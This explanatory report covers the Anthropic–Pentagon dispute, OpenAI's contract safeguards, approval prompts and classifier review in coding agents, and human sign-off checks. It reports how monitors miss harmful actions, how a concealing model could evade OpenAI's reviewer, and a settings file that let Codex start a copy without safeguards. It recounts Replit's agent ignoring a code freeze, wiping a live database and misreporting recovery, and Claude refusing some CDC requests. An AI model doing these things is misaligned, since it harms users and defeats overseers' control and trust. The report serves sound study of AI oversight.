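The majority was right that a vendor can influence a customer without a kill switch. A military that needs the best model available has to keep accepting new versions, and the vendor decides how to train them. But this is also true of OpenAI, Google and every other company that trains its own models. The Pentagon also tests each new version before approving it and can catch unwanted refusals, though tests can miss some.

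*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains how much depended on the verb "manipulate". The 2018 law lists sabotage, malicious functions and data theft, then adds "or otherwise manipulate". The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilful control, whatever the motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought the other items on the list limited it to deceptive and subversive acts. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor becomes a security risk simply by being willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

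Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full court on 13 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the designation under the 2018 law stands, and the California ruling does not affect it.

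### Replacing the vendor

Claude was the first leading AI model on classified government networks, and other contractors had built it into their own products. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove it. On 10 September, about a week after that deadline, Michael told reporters that roughly 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Claude and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that users of the Pentagon's Maven system had already switched to ChatGPT and to Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI.

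The Pentagon thus escaped Anthropic's limits by dropping the company as a supplier. In the earlier inequality, C was about six months of migration work, and L was how much better Claude had been than its replacements. Michael thought L was zero or less. He said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better", but he had an obvious interest in saying so. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to features those systems lacked, such as email access and the ability to build agents, rather than to the models.

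Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leading company can change from month to month. Using several models is sound purchasing practice, but it also means that no single vendor can enforce its conditions, because the Pentagon can move the work to a competitor that doesn't insist on them. If all the leading companies held to the same limit, L would be much larger.

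Anthropic's refusal, two lawsuits and steady press coverage made both the removal and the exact limits in dispute widely known. A vendor that stayed and let its limits weaken would attract much less attention.

### What OpenAI's contract forbids

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) (the Pentagon's current name for itself) lists three "red lines". OpenAI's technology must not be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. OpenAI also published extracts from the contract, which are narrower than the red lines.

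OpenAI's contract allows the Pentagon to use the model "for all lawful purposes", the term Anthropic refused. Under the contract, the model will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where a law, a regulation or the department's own policy "requires human control". The restriction therefore applies only when the model is directing the weapon independently and another rule already requires human control.

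The Pentagon's 2023 directive lets senior officials approve weapons that attack without further human input, so the clause would apply roughly as follows:

| Use of the model | Does the published clause forbid it? |
|---|---|
| It chooses targets for a weapon approved only for targets that an operator selects | Probably |
| It directs a weapon that officials have approved as autonomous | Probably not, because policy does not require human control of each attack |
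| It recommends targets and an officer approves them | No, because it does not direct the weapon independently |

An officer might take only a few seconds to approve each target in the last row, and the clause sets no standard for how carefully the officer has to check it.

OpenAI also maintains that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen it. The extracts only partly support this. They date the weapons directive to 25 January 2023, but in a sentence about testing. The clause on human control refers to "Department policy" with no date, so the Pentagon could read it as meaning whatever its policy is at the time. OpenAI could reply that the dated reference shows which rules both sides had in mind, or that a section it hasn't published settles which version applies.

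This disagreement matters in practice because President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive in June. But even if OpenAI won the argument, it would gain less than it suggests, because a contract fixed to the 2023 text would still permit the model to direct an autonomous weapon that the Pentagon had approved.

OpenAI strengthened the surveillance terms after publishing them. The first version ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including through personal data that the government buys from companies, which addresses part of Amodei's worry about gaps in the law. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a separate agreement to use its services. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" weaken the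 ban, because an analyst can collect a great deal about Americans while looking for somebody else. Still, the ban names a prohibited activity, whereas the weapons clause prohibits nothing unless another rule does.

### What OpenAI says it built in

OpenAI's stronger claim is that its safeguards go beyond the contract. It says it runs the model in the cloud, controls the surrounding safety software and keeps staff with security clearances "in the loop". It contrasts this with unnamed competitors that relied mainly on usage policies, which fairly describes Anthropic's position with Claude Gov. These safeguards could make a vendor's oversight much harder to remove, but the description of them is OpenAI's own, and the published contract language doesn't guarantee them.

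OpenAI argues that its model, which runs in the cloud, cannot power fully autonomous weapons because they would need "edge deployment", meaning a copy of the model on the weapon itself. A weapon that has to work without a radio link would need this, but not every autonomous weapon would, because the Pentagon's definition does not depend on where the computer is.

Suppose a cloud model takes two seconds to receive an image, analyse it and send back an instruction. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 40 metres in that time, so the model would be too slow to steer it through the last moments of an attack. The model could still identify a truck in pictures from a surveillance aircraft and send the truck's location to an armed drone with its own terminal guidance software. A cloud-only rule would not prevent either step. It would make the arrangement vulnerable to jamming, but that is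 a military drawback and does not safeguard against misuse.

The cloud's advantage is that requests have to pass through servers where somebody can check them. Anthropic handed over a finished model, so it could not check requests this way. But the protection depends on who controls those servers in a classified facility and what they let OpenAI see, and OpenAI did not explain either in its announcement.

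**The safety stack** is the software around the model, including classifiers, programs that label requests or answers as permitted or suspicious. OpenAI says running and updating the classifiers will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

A classifier can catch a request that openly describes a forbidden use more easily than an ordinary request that serves one. For example, an analyst writing a report and a program that passes the top result to a weapon might both send the model the same request, "Rank these vehicles by how dangerous they are."

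Rare violations are also hard to find among many legitimate requests. Suppose, hypothetically, that the military sends a million requests a day, of which ten cross a red line. A classifier that catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everything else would produce nine correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. People with the right clearances would have to investigate them all, and more than 99 percent would be harmless. A dangerous pattern spread over many innocent-looking requests might not set off any alarm.

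It is also unclear which limits the classifiers would enforce. OpenAI claims "full discretion" over its safety stack, but it has agreed to allow its model to be used for all lawful purposes. If the classifiers blocked the model from being used with an approved autonomous weapon, OpenAI would be upholding its red line but might be breaching its contract.

OpenAI appears to use "in the loop" loosely when it describes the role of its cleared staff. Its engineers will help the government, and its safety researchers will "help improve systems over time", but the announcement doesn't indicate that either group approves requests. They could still notice a worrying use and object to it, which nobody at Anthropic could do unless a customer mentioned one, but the government grants their clearances and can revoke them.

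Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a memo to Anthropic's staff, according to an article in the court record. His company competes with OpenAI and had just lost the Pentagon as a customer. The phrase is too dismissive if OpenAI can see and block requests, though it fits the weapons clause better.

OpenAI's last resort is to end the contract if the Pentagon violates it, but it would first have to find out about the violation.

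### The ban on vendor control

On 5 June President Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum that also ordered the new weapons directive. Section 2(c), on reliability, requires national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that troops depend on for their missions, or "materially modify" it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". Agencies can do this through contracts "or other means".

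Because the rule covers "capability," a vendor with an off switch would not comply by promising never to use it. The government evidently agrees on this point with critics of its own contracts, who don't think a promise is enough when the other side can break it.

OpenAI's design seems to conflict with the rule more than Anthropic's did. Anthropic could not access Claude Gov after delivering it. If OpenAI runs its model in the cloud and controls the filters, it can presumably block requests and perhaps stop the service. Michael's complaint that a vendor could disable a model during an operation fits OpenAI's published description better than the system he was criticising.

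The extent to which the memorandum leaves OpenAI's safeguards intact depends on which actions its words about approval cover. They may cover only modifying a system, in which case a vendor could never have the power to block or disable one, or they may cover all the listed actions. The second reading is supported by the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), which bars any entity from disabling, degrading or modifying such a system "without prior approval".

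| Vendor's safeguard | If blocking is never allowed | If approval is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Filters that block requests | Prohibited | Allowed if the government approves the filters and any major changes |
| Filters that only report requests | Allowed | Allowed |
| Refusals trained into the model | Unclear, since the vendor cannot alter a delivered model but chose how it behaves | Allowed if the government accepts that version |
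| Switching off the service after a violation | Prohibited | Allowed only with the government's consent |

Under the more generous reading, a vendor can keep the safeguards its customer approves. OpenAI would no longer have full discretion over its classifiers, because it would need the government's approval to update them to catch a new kind of misuse. The agency that approves the safeguards might also be the one whose conduct they restrict. Filters that only report misuse would probably be allowed under either reading, and they could be valuable if the reports went to someone outside the military with the power to act on them.

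Section 3(b) adds a penalty by directing agencies, as far as the law allows, to terminate the contracts, including subcontracts, of companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year at a time and must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. Breaking Defense points out that these exceptions could accommodate Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that the NSA was using despite the dispute. A company whose product agencies badly need may therefore keep its contracts for a time without complying, while one that is easier to replace would have to comply.

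The memorandum may already have changed OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's page still showed the February and March wording on 16 June, 11 days after Trump signed the memorandum, but the company and the Pentagon could have amended the contract without updating the page. Since then the military's use of ChatGPT has grown to include Maven and GenAI.mil. If the Pentagon now has to approve changes to the safety stack, or has asked OpenAI to stop blocking certain requests, outsiders would have no obvious way to tell.

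### Who should be able to refuse

The government's best argument concerns democratic authority. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws and funds the military, and officers answer to both. Nobody elected Amodei or OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. One vendor might use a veto to prevent mass surveillance, but another could use it to protect its business in a hostile country or to refuse help to an ally its owners dislike.

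War makes the problem more urgent. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits at a meeting in December 2025, but that the Pentagon would have had to call the company in real time to get one. A commander facing a missile attack wouldn't have time to do that. The government could also point to an incident in 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency was using the commercial model, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem, but the same failure during a battle could lead to deaths. At the appeal hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Nobody can fully predict what a model will refuse, even though a lawyer can read the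 limits in a contract in advance. Even a critic of the designation, writing for Lawfare, accepted that from the government's perspective Claude raised real concerns about vendor reliability.

The companies argue that a developer knows from testing how its model fails, and that selling the model for a task it can't perform safely would be irresponsible. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from understanding Claude's "edge cases, and failure modes", not from a wish to second-guess military operations. He publicly accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. On this view, Anthropic was declining to sell something, as any business may, and the Pentagon remained free to buy it elsewhere.

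The companies can also argue that an outside party is most useful when the government is tempted to overstep. Surveillance laws predate AI systems that can combine scattered records about millions of people, and Congress is slow to update them. If every supplier must accept any lawful use, no supplier can object in the meantime.

The designation may discourage suppliers from objecting even when they have good technical reasons. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) describes a brief in which 17 former national security officials warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". OpenAI also opposed the designation, although it had taken over some of Anthropic's work, and a group of employees from OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

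The government argues persuasively against a veto that a company could use in the middle of an operation. Its argument is weaker against a limit that both sides write down beforehand, because commanders can plan around the limit or choose another model. The companies are more convincing on weapons than on surveillance, because Claude's developer is well placed to judge whether it can reliably tell a soldier from a civilian. Legislators should decide how much a government may watch its citizens, even if they have been slow to address the issue.

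Vendors also may not hold to their limits. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations, and OpenAI accepted a clause much narrower than its red line. Both companies want government business, and either could relax its remaining limits in a later contract that the public never sees.

Congress could remove much of the need to rely on vendors. If a statute prohibited mass domestic surveillance with AI, or attacks that no person had authorised, "any lawful use" would exclude them in every vendor's contract. The rule on attacks would also strengthen OpenAI's weapons clause, because the law would then require the human control that the clause mentions. The Pentagon could still break such a law in secret, so someone outside the department would need access to the records of how it uses the models.

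## Approval prompts in AI coding agents

A coding agent writes software by editing files and running commands, often on a programmer's own computer. Before a risky step, it may show an approval prompt, which asks the person to allow that step. The prompt works much like the approval setting on the invoice-paying agent. The companies that sell coding agents also provide ways to turn the prompts off, which usually makes the agents faster.

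### How an agent asks

The language model inside a coding agent can't run anything itself. It produces the text of a command, and an ordinary program around the model decides what happens next. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the process is roughly as follows:

1. The model proposes a command, such as one that deletes a folder of old files.
2. The program compares the command with the user's rules. A "deny" rule blocks it, an "allow" rule lets it run and an "ask" rule triggers a prompt.
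3. If no rule applies, the program follows its current mode. In Manual mode it lets the model read files but stops before most edits, commands and network connections.
4. The program displays the command, and the person allows or refuses it.
5. The program returns the result or the refusal to the model, which plans its next step.

As long as Manual mode is on, the person is in the loop for every command that needs approval.

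### Modes, and who can change them

Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes settings that range from asking the user about most actions to asking about almost none. OpenAI offers a similar range for its coding agent, Codex, which normally runs commands in a sandbox that limits the files and network connections they can reach.

| Mode | What runs without a person's approval |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual | Mostly reading |
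| Claude Code, accept edits | Also edits and common file commands in the project folder |
| Claude Code, auto | Routine actions, and others that a second AI model approves |
| Claude Code, don't ask | Reading and pre-approved actions; the program refuses nearly everything else |
| Claude Code, bypass permissions | Almost everything |
| Codex, untrusted | Commands on a trusted list |
| Codex, on request | Work inside the sandbox |
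| Codex, on request with auto-review | Also actions outside the sandbox that a second agent approves |
| Codex, full access | Everything |

"Don't ask" is stricter than its name suggests. It fails closed by refusing any action that would otherwise need a prompt.

A Claude Code user can switch between most modes during a session by pressing Shift+Tab. The prompt for a shell command may also include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode". Bypass mode takes slightly more effort because the user has to enable it when starting the program and accept a warning the first time. A few prompts remain even in bypass mode, such as the one before a command that would delete the user's home folder. If nobody answers within two minutes, the program refuses the command. Anthropic provides a variable that removes this prompt too, called `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`.

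Administrators can prevent their staff from using auto or bypass mode. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes requirements, which users can't override, from defaults, which they can change during a session. According to *Running Codex safely*, OpenAI requires the sandbox and turns on automatic review for Codex use inside the company.

The vendor chooses which mode a new session starts in. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an optional preview. On 14 August Anthropic began making it the default for individual and team plans, and by November it was the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan. People who had already chosen another mode kept it, and organisations with Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law still start in Manual mode. Everyone else now has to opt in to manual approval, which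 used to be the default.

In the earlier inequality, C is now at most a key press, and L is close to zero because the agent can write the same code without the prompts. For G, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of auto mode at business customers submit about 25 percent more proposed code changes, though some of these users may already have been more productive.

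The user can see the current mode on screen, and Anthropic announced the new default publicly. But a client who later receives the software can't tell from the code whether anyone approved the commands that produced it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and only 20 percent reported logging or auditing the agents' actions.

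### How often people say yes

Users approve nearly every prompt. Anthropic put the share at 93 percent in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and at 97 percent in August. A high approval rate alone doesn't show that people are inattentive, because if 97 of 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly careful person will approve 97. OpenAI's automated reviewer examines every request it receives and approves about 99 percent.

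Experienced users skip more of the prompts. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), covers all interactive use of Claude Code by people who signed up after 19 September 2025, when manual approval was the default. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of work steps, compared with 5 percent for new users.

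Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people move from approving each step (in the loop) to intervening when something goes wrong (on the loop). That is plausible, but part of the increase may have occurred because people who distrusted the agent stopped using it long before their 750th session.

Others leave the prompts on but write rules that make them rare. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing certain shell commands. Many of these rules permit any command that starts with "python". In practice, such a rule allows almost everything, because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found the same Python rule among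 a sizeable minority of OpenAI's staff. They also found a settings file that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with its safeguards off.

These users evidently do exercise judgment when the agent shows them something they care about, such as a design they will have to live with. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, people interrupted the agent in 3.5 to 5.2 percent of turns but pushed back on its response after about 46 percent of the prompts they had written. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of its requests to take a single action.

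### Approving without reading

The best evidence that people miss dangerous requests comes from an experiment Anthropic commissioned. A research company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks with an agent. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

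The testers were not working on their own projects, and people are probably more careful when their own files are at stake. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. But the decline during a session is harder to dismiss, because the testers had equally little at stake throughout.

Wu and colleagues' survey suggests that many developers who review code carefully are still careless about approval prompts. Of the developers who thoroughly reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the others, 67 percent did, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Code review can miss the harm these actions cause, because a command can leak a password or delete a database without leaving any trace in the finished code.

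Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had not. This may be because people who approve freely run into more problems. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving actions less carefully than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action.

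The survey relied on volunteers' own descriptions of their behaviour, and the researchers discarded almost two-thirds of the 583 submissions, many because people had answered too quickly. The survey can't show how common these habits are among all developers. It does hint at how to improve prompts, because developers who inspected diffs, which list the exact lines that changed, were less likely to approve several of the riskiest actions with little scrutiny, including destructive commands.

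### Whether oversight wears people out

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the problem gets worse with use. People supervising an agent also have their own work to finish, and the agent produces plans, commands and results faster than anyone can read them, so their attention drops. They also get less practice at the underlying work, which makes them worse at judging whether the agent is doing it well. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, observing that operators become less prepared to take over as machines do more of the work.

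Mitchell and colleagues describe a further risk specific to AI. Developers often train models on people's approvals and complaints, so if tired users approve whatever is short and confident, a model may learn to produce confident summaries that discourage checking.

The evidence for inattention is good, and the decline among Anthropic's testers is consistent with it. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is less direct, because it comes largely from other uses of AI, including a study that recorded brain activity while people wrote essays. The feedback loop through training is a plausible risk, but Mitchell and colleagues have not observed it.

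They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. They agree with another objection, that better tools would help, but think tools can't replace rest, training and time.

Their remedies include scheduled breaks, rotating people between tasks, and giving the overseer's job to someone who does not benefit from the agent's output. They also propose "canaries", known errors that an organisation plants to see whether the overseer catches them. Anthropic's dangerous command worked this way, and a company could run the same test on its own staff. But most of these measures are as easy to remove as the prompts, because the agent works equally well without them.

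### A model in the approver's place

Vendors have responded to users approving actions inattentively by having another model decide what to approve. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can mostly read files and edit the project without a check, while a classifier decides whether to allow other actions. In the design Anthropic described at launch, a fast first stage makes a yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage reviews only the actions the first one flagged.

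The classifier in that design receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might be persuasive but wrong, or the content of files and web pages, where an attacker might hide instructions. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and the classifier blocked the agent when it tried to grant full administrative control of the cloud account.

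When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the person for approval. If the classifier returns no decision, the program refuses the action. This gate therefore fails closed, unlike the home-made approval queue that stopped working when a file was missing.

Trębacz and colleagues give the main reasons for automatic review at OpenAI. Constant prompts make long tasks impractical, and frustrated users turn off the safeguards altogether. The agent may also treat an approval requirement as an obstacle to its task, whereas a separate reviewer has no task of its own to finish.

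Both companies have published error rates:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents | Blocked 0.4 percent |
| Anthropic: 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed 17 percent |
| Anthropic: 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Missed 5.7 percent |
| OpenAI: requests that users had approved | Approved 99.1 percent |
| OpenAI: artificial cases of an agent overstepping | Missed 9.7 percent |

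The 17 percent figure represents about nine actions, so with sampling error the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. "Clean up the PR", for instance, does not authorise an agent to overwrite a project's shared history. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. In the tester experiment it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent.

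Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

A command's text may not reveal what it will do, whoever reads it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", which normally deletes temporary files. What it deletes depends on a separate file in the project, and in one version of the example it erases the source code. The researchers tested six existing approval systems on tasks with such hidden dangers, and harm occurred in 35 to 94 percent of the tasks, depending on the system. Their own system, Caper, runs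 each command in a sealed copy of the workspace, examines what changed and then keeps or discards the result. This cut the rate to 7.8 percent. The comparison included auto mode, but ran it with other companies' models as both agent and classifier, so it doesn't measure Anthropic's product.

Caper can't undo effects outside the copy, such as a sent email, so it has to cut off network access. Trębacz and colleagues warn that OpenAI's reviewer would not protect against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions.

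### Fewer prompts

Defenders of automatic approval can reply that it improves human oversight by saving people's attention for the decisions that need it. In OpenAI's illustration of its internal use, 9,280 out of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. The automatic reviewer instead approves 713 and denies seven. The agent finds another way in four of the denied cases, and the user has to answer three questions.

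A person can think properly about three questions. The tester experiment supports this reasoning, since people caught more dangerous commands when they had seen fewer prompts. The testers also caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through, so requiring routine human approval as well as the classifier's would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

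That estimate applies to people who approve prompts the way the testers did. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The experiment compared the classifier with people answering a stream of mostly routine prompts. A better test of the reply would plant dangerous commands among a handful of well-chosen prompts and measure how many of them people caught.

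An agent that prompts less often does not necessarily prompt at the right times. In Wu and colleagues' survey of developers, 65 percent wanted an agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57 percent wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Auto mode instead encourages Claude to keep working without asking for clarification. Users can add "ask" rules, for example to require their approval for every transfer of code to a shared project, but they have to know that they want them. When the classifier wrongly approves an action, even an attentive user gets no prompt.

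The reply is strongest where users would otherwise run the agent in bypass mode or click through prompts out of habit, as they do in a large share of use. It is a weaker reason to remove prompts that someone reads.

### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur and investor, was building an application with Replit, an online service whose AI agent writes and runs programs. He had told the agent in writing to make no more changes without his permission. The agent still ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Its messages then indicated that he could not recover the data, but he restored it with Replit's rollback function.

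The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" is poor evidence of the cause, because a model's account of its own behaviour may not match what produced it. More importantly, the freeze existed only as text for the model to consider. Nothing between the model and the database checked whether Lemkin had given permission, so the command ran exactly as it would have without the instruction.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the service would automatically separate test databases from live ones. He also promised easier recovery from backups and a mode for planning without changing code. With separate databases, the same mistaken command would erase only test data, even if the model did not follow its instructions and nobody was watching.

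Claude Code's documentation shows some of the steps in between. If a user writes "don't push", meaning that the agent should not send code to a shared project, the classifier treats this as a reason to block the action. But when a conversation gets long, the program may condense it and lose the message, so Anthropic recommends a "deny" rule for a firm guarantee. Applied to a live database, the options compare as follows:

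| Safeguard | What could defeat it |
|---|---|
| An instruction to the agent | The model doesn't follow it |
| An instruction that a classifier also reads | The classifier misjudges the command, or the message is no longer in the conversation |
| A rule that blocks certain commands | The agent uses a command that the rule doesn't match |
| A separate test database | Someone gives the agent access to the live one, or publishes a harmful change |

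Separating the test and live systems limits the damage an agent can do, like the hardware interlocks AECL added to the Therac-25, but it isn't human oversight. The finished application still has to reach the live system, and a change that works on test data can destroy real records. A person is needed at that point only if publishing requires a credential that the person holds and the agent doesn't.

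## AI agents that need a human signature or credential to finish

An agent can do all the preparation for a task and still be unable to complete it. For example, it may write a code change that a server won't accept until another person approves it, or fill in a payment that only the account holder can authorise. These checks take place on a system that the agent doesn't run, unlike an approval prompt on a user's own computer, which the user can switch off. Troops are in a similar position when their nuclear weapon needs a code from a higher authority.

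How hard it is to remove the person depends on where the check takes place, who administers it and whether that administrator can waive it alone.

### A second person's review of code

Programmers usually keep shared code in a repository, often on the website GitHub. To change the main version, a programmer or an agent opens a pull request, a proposal that shows which lines would change. Repository administrators can require one or more approvals before anyone can merge the proposal. If an approval is missing, GitHub's servers block the merge, whatever mode the coding agent is in.

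By default, the rule requiring review doesn't apply to administrators, according to GitHub's *About protected branches*. They can remove their own exemption, but anyone who can edit the rule can restore it. One administrator can therefore usually waive the review alone, and an agent using an administrator's credentials may be able to merge its own code without review.

GitHub has an extra rule for Copilot, its own coding agent. If a repository requires approvals, the person who asked Copilot for a change can't supply one of them, as GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains. Otherwise one person could direct the agent and approve the result without anyone else looking at it.

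Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot's reviews count towards a pull request's required approvals. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes the option as off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. With the option on, a pull request can meet a one-approval requirement without a second person reading the code. The pull request shows that Copilot approved it, but a client who knows only that every change needs an approval might never find out.

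### A payment that needs a second authoriser

Many business bank accounts offer dual authorisation, in which one person enters a payment and another approves it. The bank's servers enforce the rule, while the company's administrators decide who may approve payments and the amount above which approval is required. If a single administrator can raise that amount or create a new user, that person can bypass the approver. Some banks therefore require two administrators to agree to such changes.

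An agent can take over the first role and leave the second to a person. Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe, has worked this way for agents since April 2026. Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* sets out the steps:

1. The agent asks to spend a specific amount at a specific seller and explains the purchase in at least 100 characters.
2. The customer approves or declines on Link's website or in its app.
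3. If the customer approves, Link gives the agent a credential for that one purchase, such as a card number that works once.
4. The agent pays the seller without ever seeing the customer's real card number.

If the customer doesn't answer within 30 minutes, the request expires and the agent gets no credential. The agent's developer can't waive the approval, because Link issues the credential. Nous Research's *Stripe Link CLI Skill* tells the company's agent, Hermes, that it "cannot self-approve". That instruction describes a limit that Link enforces, whereas nothing enforced the written instruction for Replit's agent to wait for permission.

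Konrad (2026) reported in *Data* that Link powered about 200 agents by October 2026. Stripe administers the rule that a person must review each request, and may relax it. In the launch announcement, *Giving agents the ability to pay*, Hill wrote that each request needs this review "today" and that Stripe planned to let people choose when agents can act without it.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) already includes both arrangements. Google announced it in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 firms, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. In the direct mode of AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol* specification, the user sees the final basket and signs for it, and the merchant and the payment credential provider both verify the authorisation. In the autonomous mode, the user signs only a set of limits, and the agent later signs for a purchase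 within them. The merchant can tell the two modes apart because an autonomous purchase arrives with the user's signed limits and the agent's signature.

### Threshold signatures

A threshold signature requires any *k* of *n* key holders to sign. Under a 2-of-3 rule, for example, a payment needs signatures from any two of a company's three directors. In the simplest version, usually called multi-signature, each director has a separate key, and the program that controls the money counts the valid signatures.

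In the strict version there is only one key, and no director has all of it. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the key is like the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. If the line is y = 7 + 3x, the key is 7, and the directors receive the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but one point isn't enough because infinitely many lines pass through it. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one point reveals nothing about the key. To sign, two directors each use their own point to compute part of a signature, without sharing the points. The parts combine into a signature that anyone can verify in the normal way.

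Cryptocurrency owners often use one of these methods. No administrator can waive the signature rule alone, because the computers that record transfers reject any without a valid signature or the required number of signatures, and changing the list of key holders usually takes the same number.

Some products with a *k*-of-*n* rule give less protection. In an enterprise service from Ledger, a French company that makes devices for storing keys, a hardware module signs once a request satisfies a policy. The policy might require approval from three of five people, including the chief financial officer, or it might let an agent make certain transactions without human approval. Whoever can change the policy can lower *k*, so the protection also depends on how many people it takes to change the policy.

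| | Required code review | Payment with a second authoriser | Threshold signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the check takes place | GitHub's servers | The bank's or payment company's servers | Wherever the signatures are verified, such as a cryptocurrency network |
| Who administers the rule | The repository's administrators | The company's administrators at a bank; Stripe for Link | Usually the key holders together |
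| Can one administrator waive it? | Usually | At a bank, it depends on the account; at Link, the agent's developer can't but Stripe could | No, unless that person has *k* keys |

A 2-of-3 signing rule requires any two of three keys. If a company gives two of the keys to programs, those programs can meet the threshold without any human involvement.

### Credentials for one action

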